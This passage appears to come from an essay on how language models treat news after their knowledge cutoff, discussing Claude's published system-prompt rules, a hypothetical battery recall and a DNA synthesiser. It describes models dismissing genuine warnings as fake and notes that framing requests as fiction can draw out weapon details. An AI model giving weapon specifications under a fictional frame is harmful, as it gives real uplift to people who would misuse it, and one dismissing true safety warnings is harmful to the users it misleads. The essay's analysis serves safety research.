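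In that case, accurate older knowledge made a new fact look like a familiar falsehood. The same could happen with the battery if a model had learned that early rumours of fires were unfounded and then read a genuine report of a fire. Anthropic can write a notice about a president, but nobody will write one for every new battery.

Instructions also don't show that a model follows them. Claude's performance on the Maduro question fits the current rule, but that was one question to an earlier model, which may have searched the web. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the published prompts cover only some chats with web search off. Anthropic doesn't publish the versions for chats with search on, where the model has to decide whether to believe what it finds. The prompts also don't apply to software that other companies build on Claude through its programming interface. A laboratory assistant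 built that way for the DNA synthesiser would get its instructions from its own developer.

Some of the prompt's rules could cover dangers that nobody foresaw. Claude has to consider whether its answer would give "meaningful uplift" towards building or using a weapon of any kind. Like the general purpose criterion in the Chemical Weapons Convention, this rule doesn't depend on a list. For everything else, Claude should by default help unless doing so would create "a concrete, specific risk of serious harm". Claude would therefore help with a battery that has an undiscovered fault, because the model can't name the risk. This is right for most new products, but the householder must rely on whatever cautions the model adds.

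The prompt's rule on children's medicines is a better template for handling new products. When someone asks about a dose, Claude should find the product's label. If it can't, it should give no figure from memory and refer the person to the label, a pharmacist or a doctor. Under a similar rule for batteries, the model would check the current manual and the recall database before giving any installation advice.

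### How disbelief could affect hazards

None of the cases above involved a dangerous product or a genuine safety warning, so the link from disbelief to harm is conjecture. Disbelief could plausibly lead to harm in two ways.

A model might mistake a real device for fiction and discuss it more freely. A technician's questions about a new DNA synthesiser could look like research for a novel, and the model might then speculate about what the machine could make. Anthropic partly guards against this by telling Claude in its prompt that a weapon specification is still a weapon specification when it appears in a story. A model would have to apply that rule when it wrongly believes something is fiction, as well as when a user pretends it is.

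The model could also dismiss a true warning. For example, it might tell the householder that the pasted recall notice is a scam because the date is wrong or because it has no record of the battery. This seems more likely than the first possibility, because Gemini 3 and ChatGPT have already rejected accurate reports in similar terms. Researchers could easily test this by giving a model the same recall notice with dates before and after its cutoff, with search on and off, and counting how often it dismisses each version.

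A model can act on a warning without being sure it is genuine. Suppose it thinks the recall notice is 90% likely to be fake, but a genuine notice would mean the battery is dangerous. The chance of danger is then at least 10%. In the earlier example with invented numbers, helping stopped being worthwhile when the chance of danger rose above 4.8%, or above 9.1% if the model added good safety advice. So even a model that thinks the notice is probably fake should tell the householder to check with the maker before mounting anything.

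The same reasoning doesn't apply to reassuring documents. If someone pastes in a safety certificate for the battery and the model wrongly accepts it, the battery could start a fire under the stairs, whereas if the model wrongly accepts a forged recall notice, the householder only makes an unnecessary phone call.
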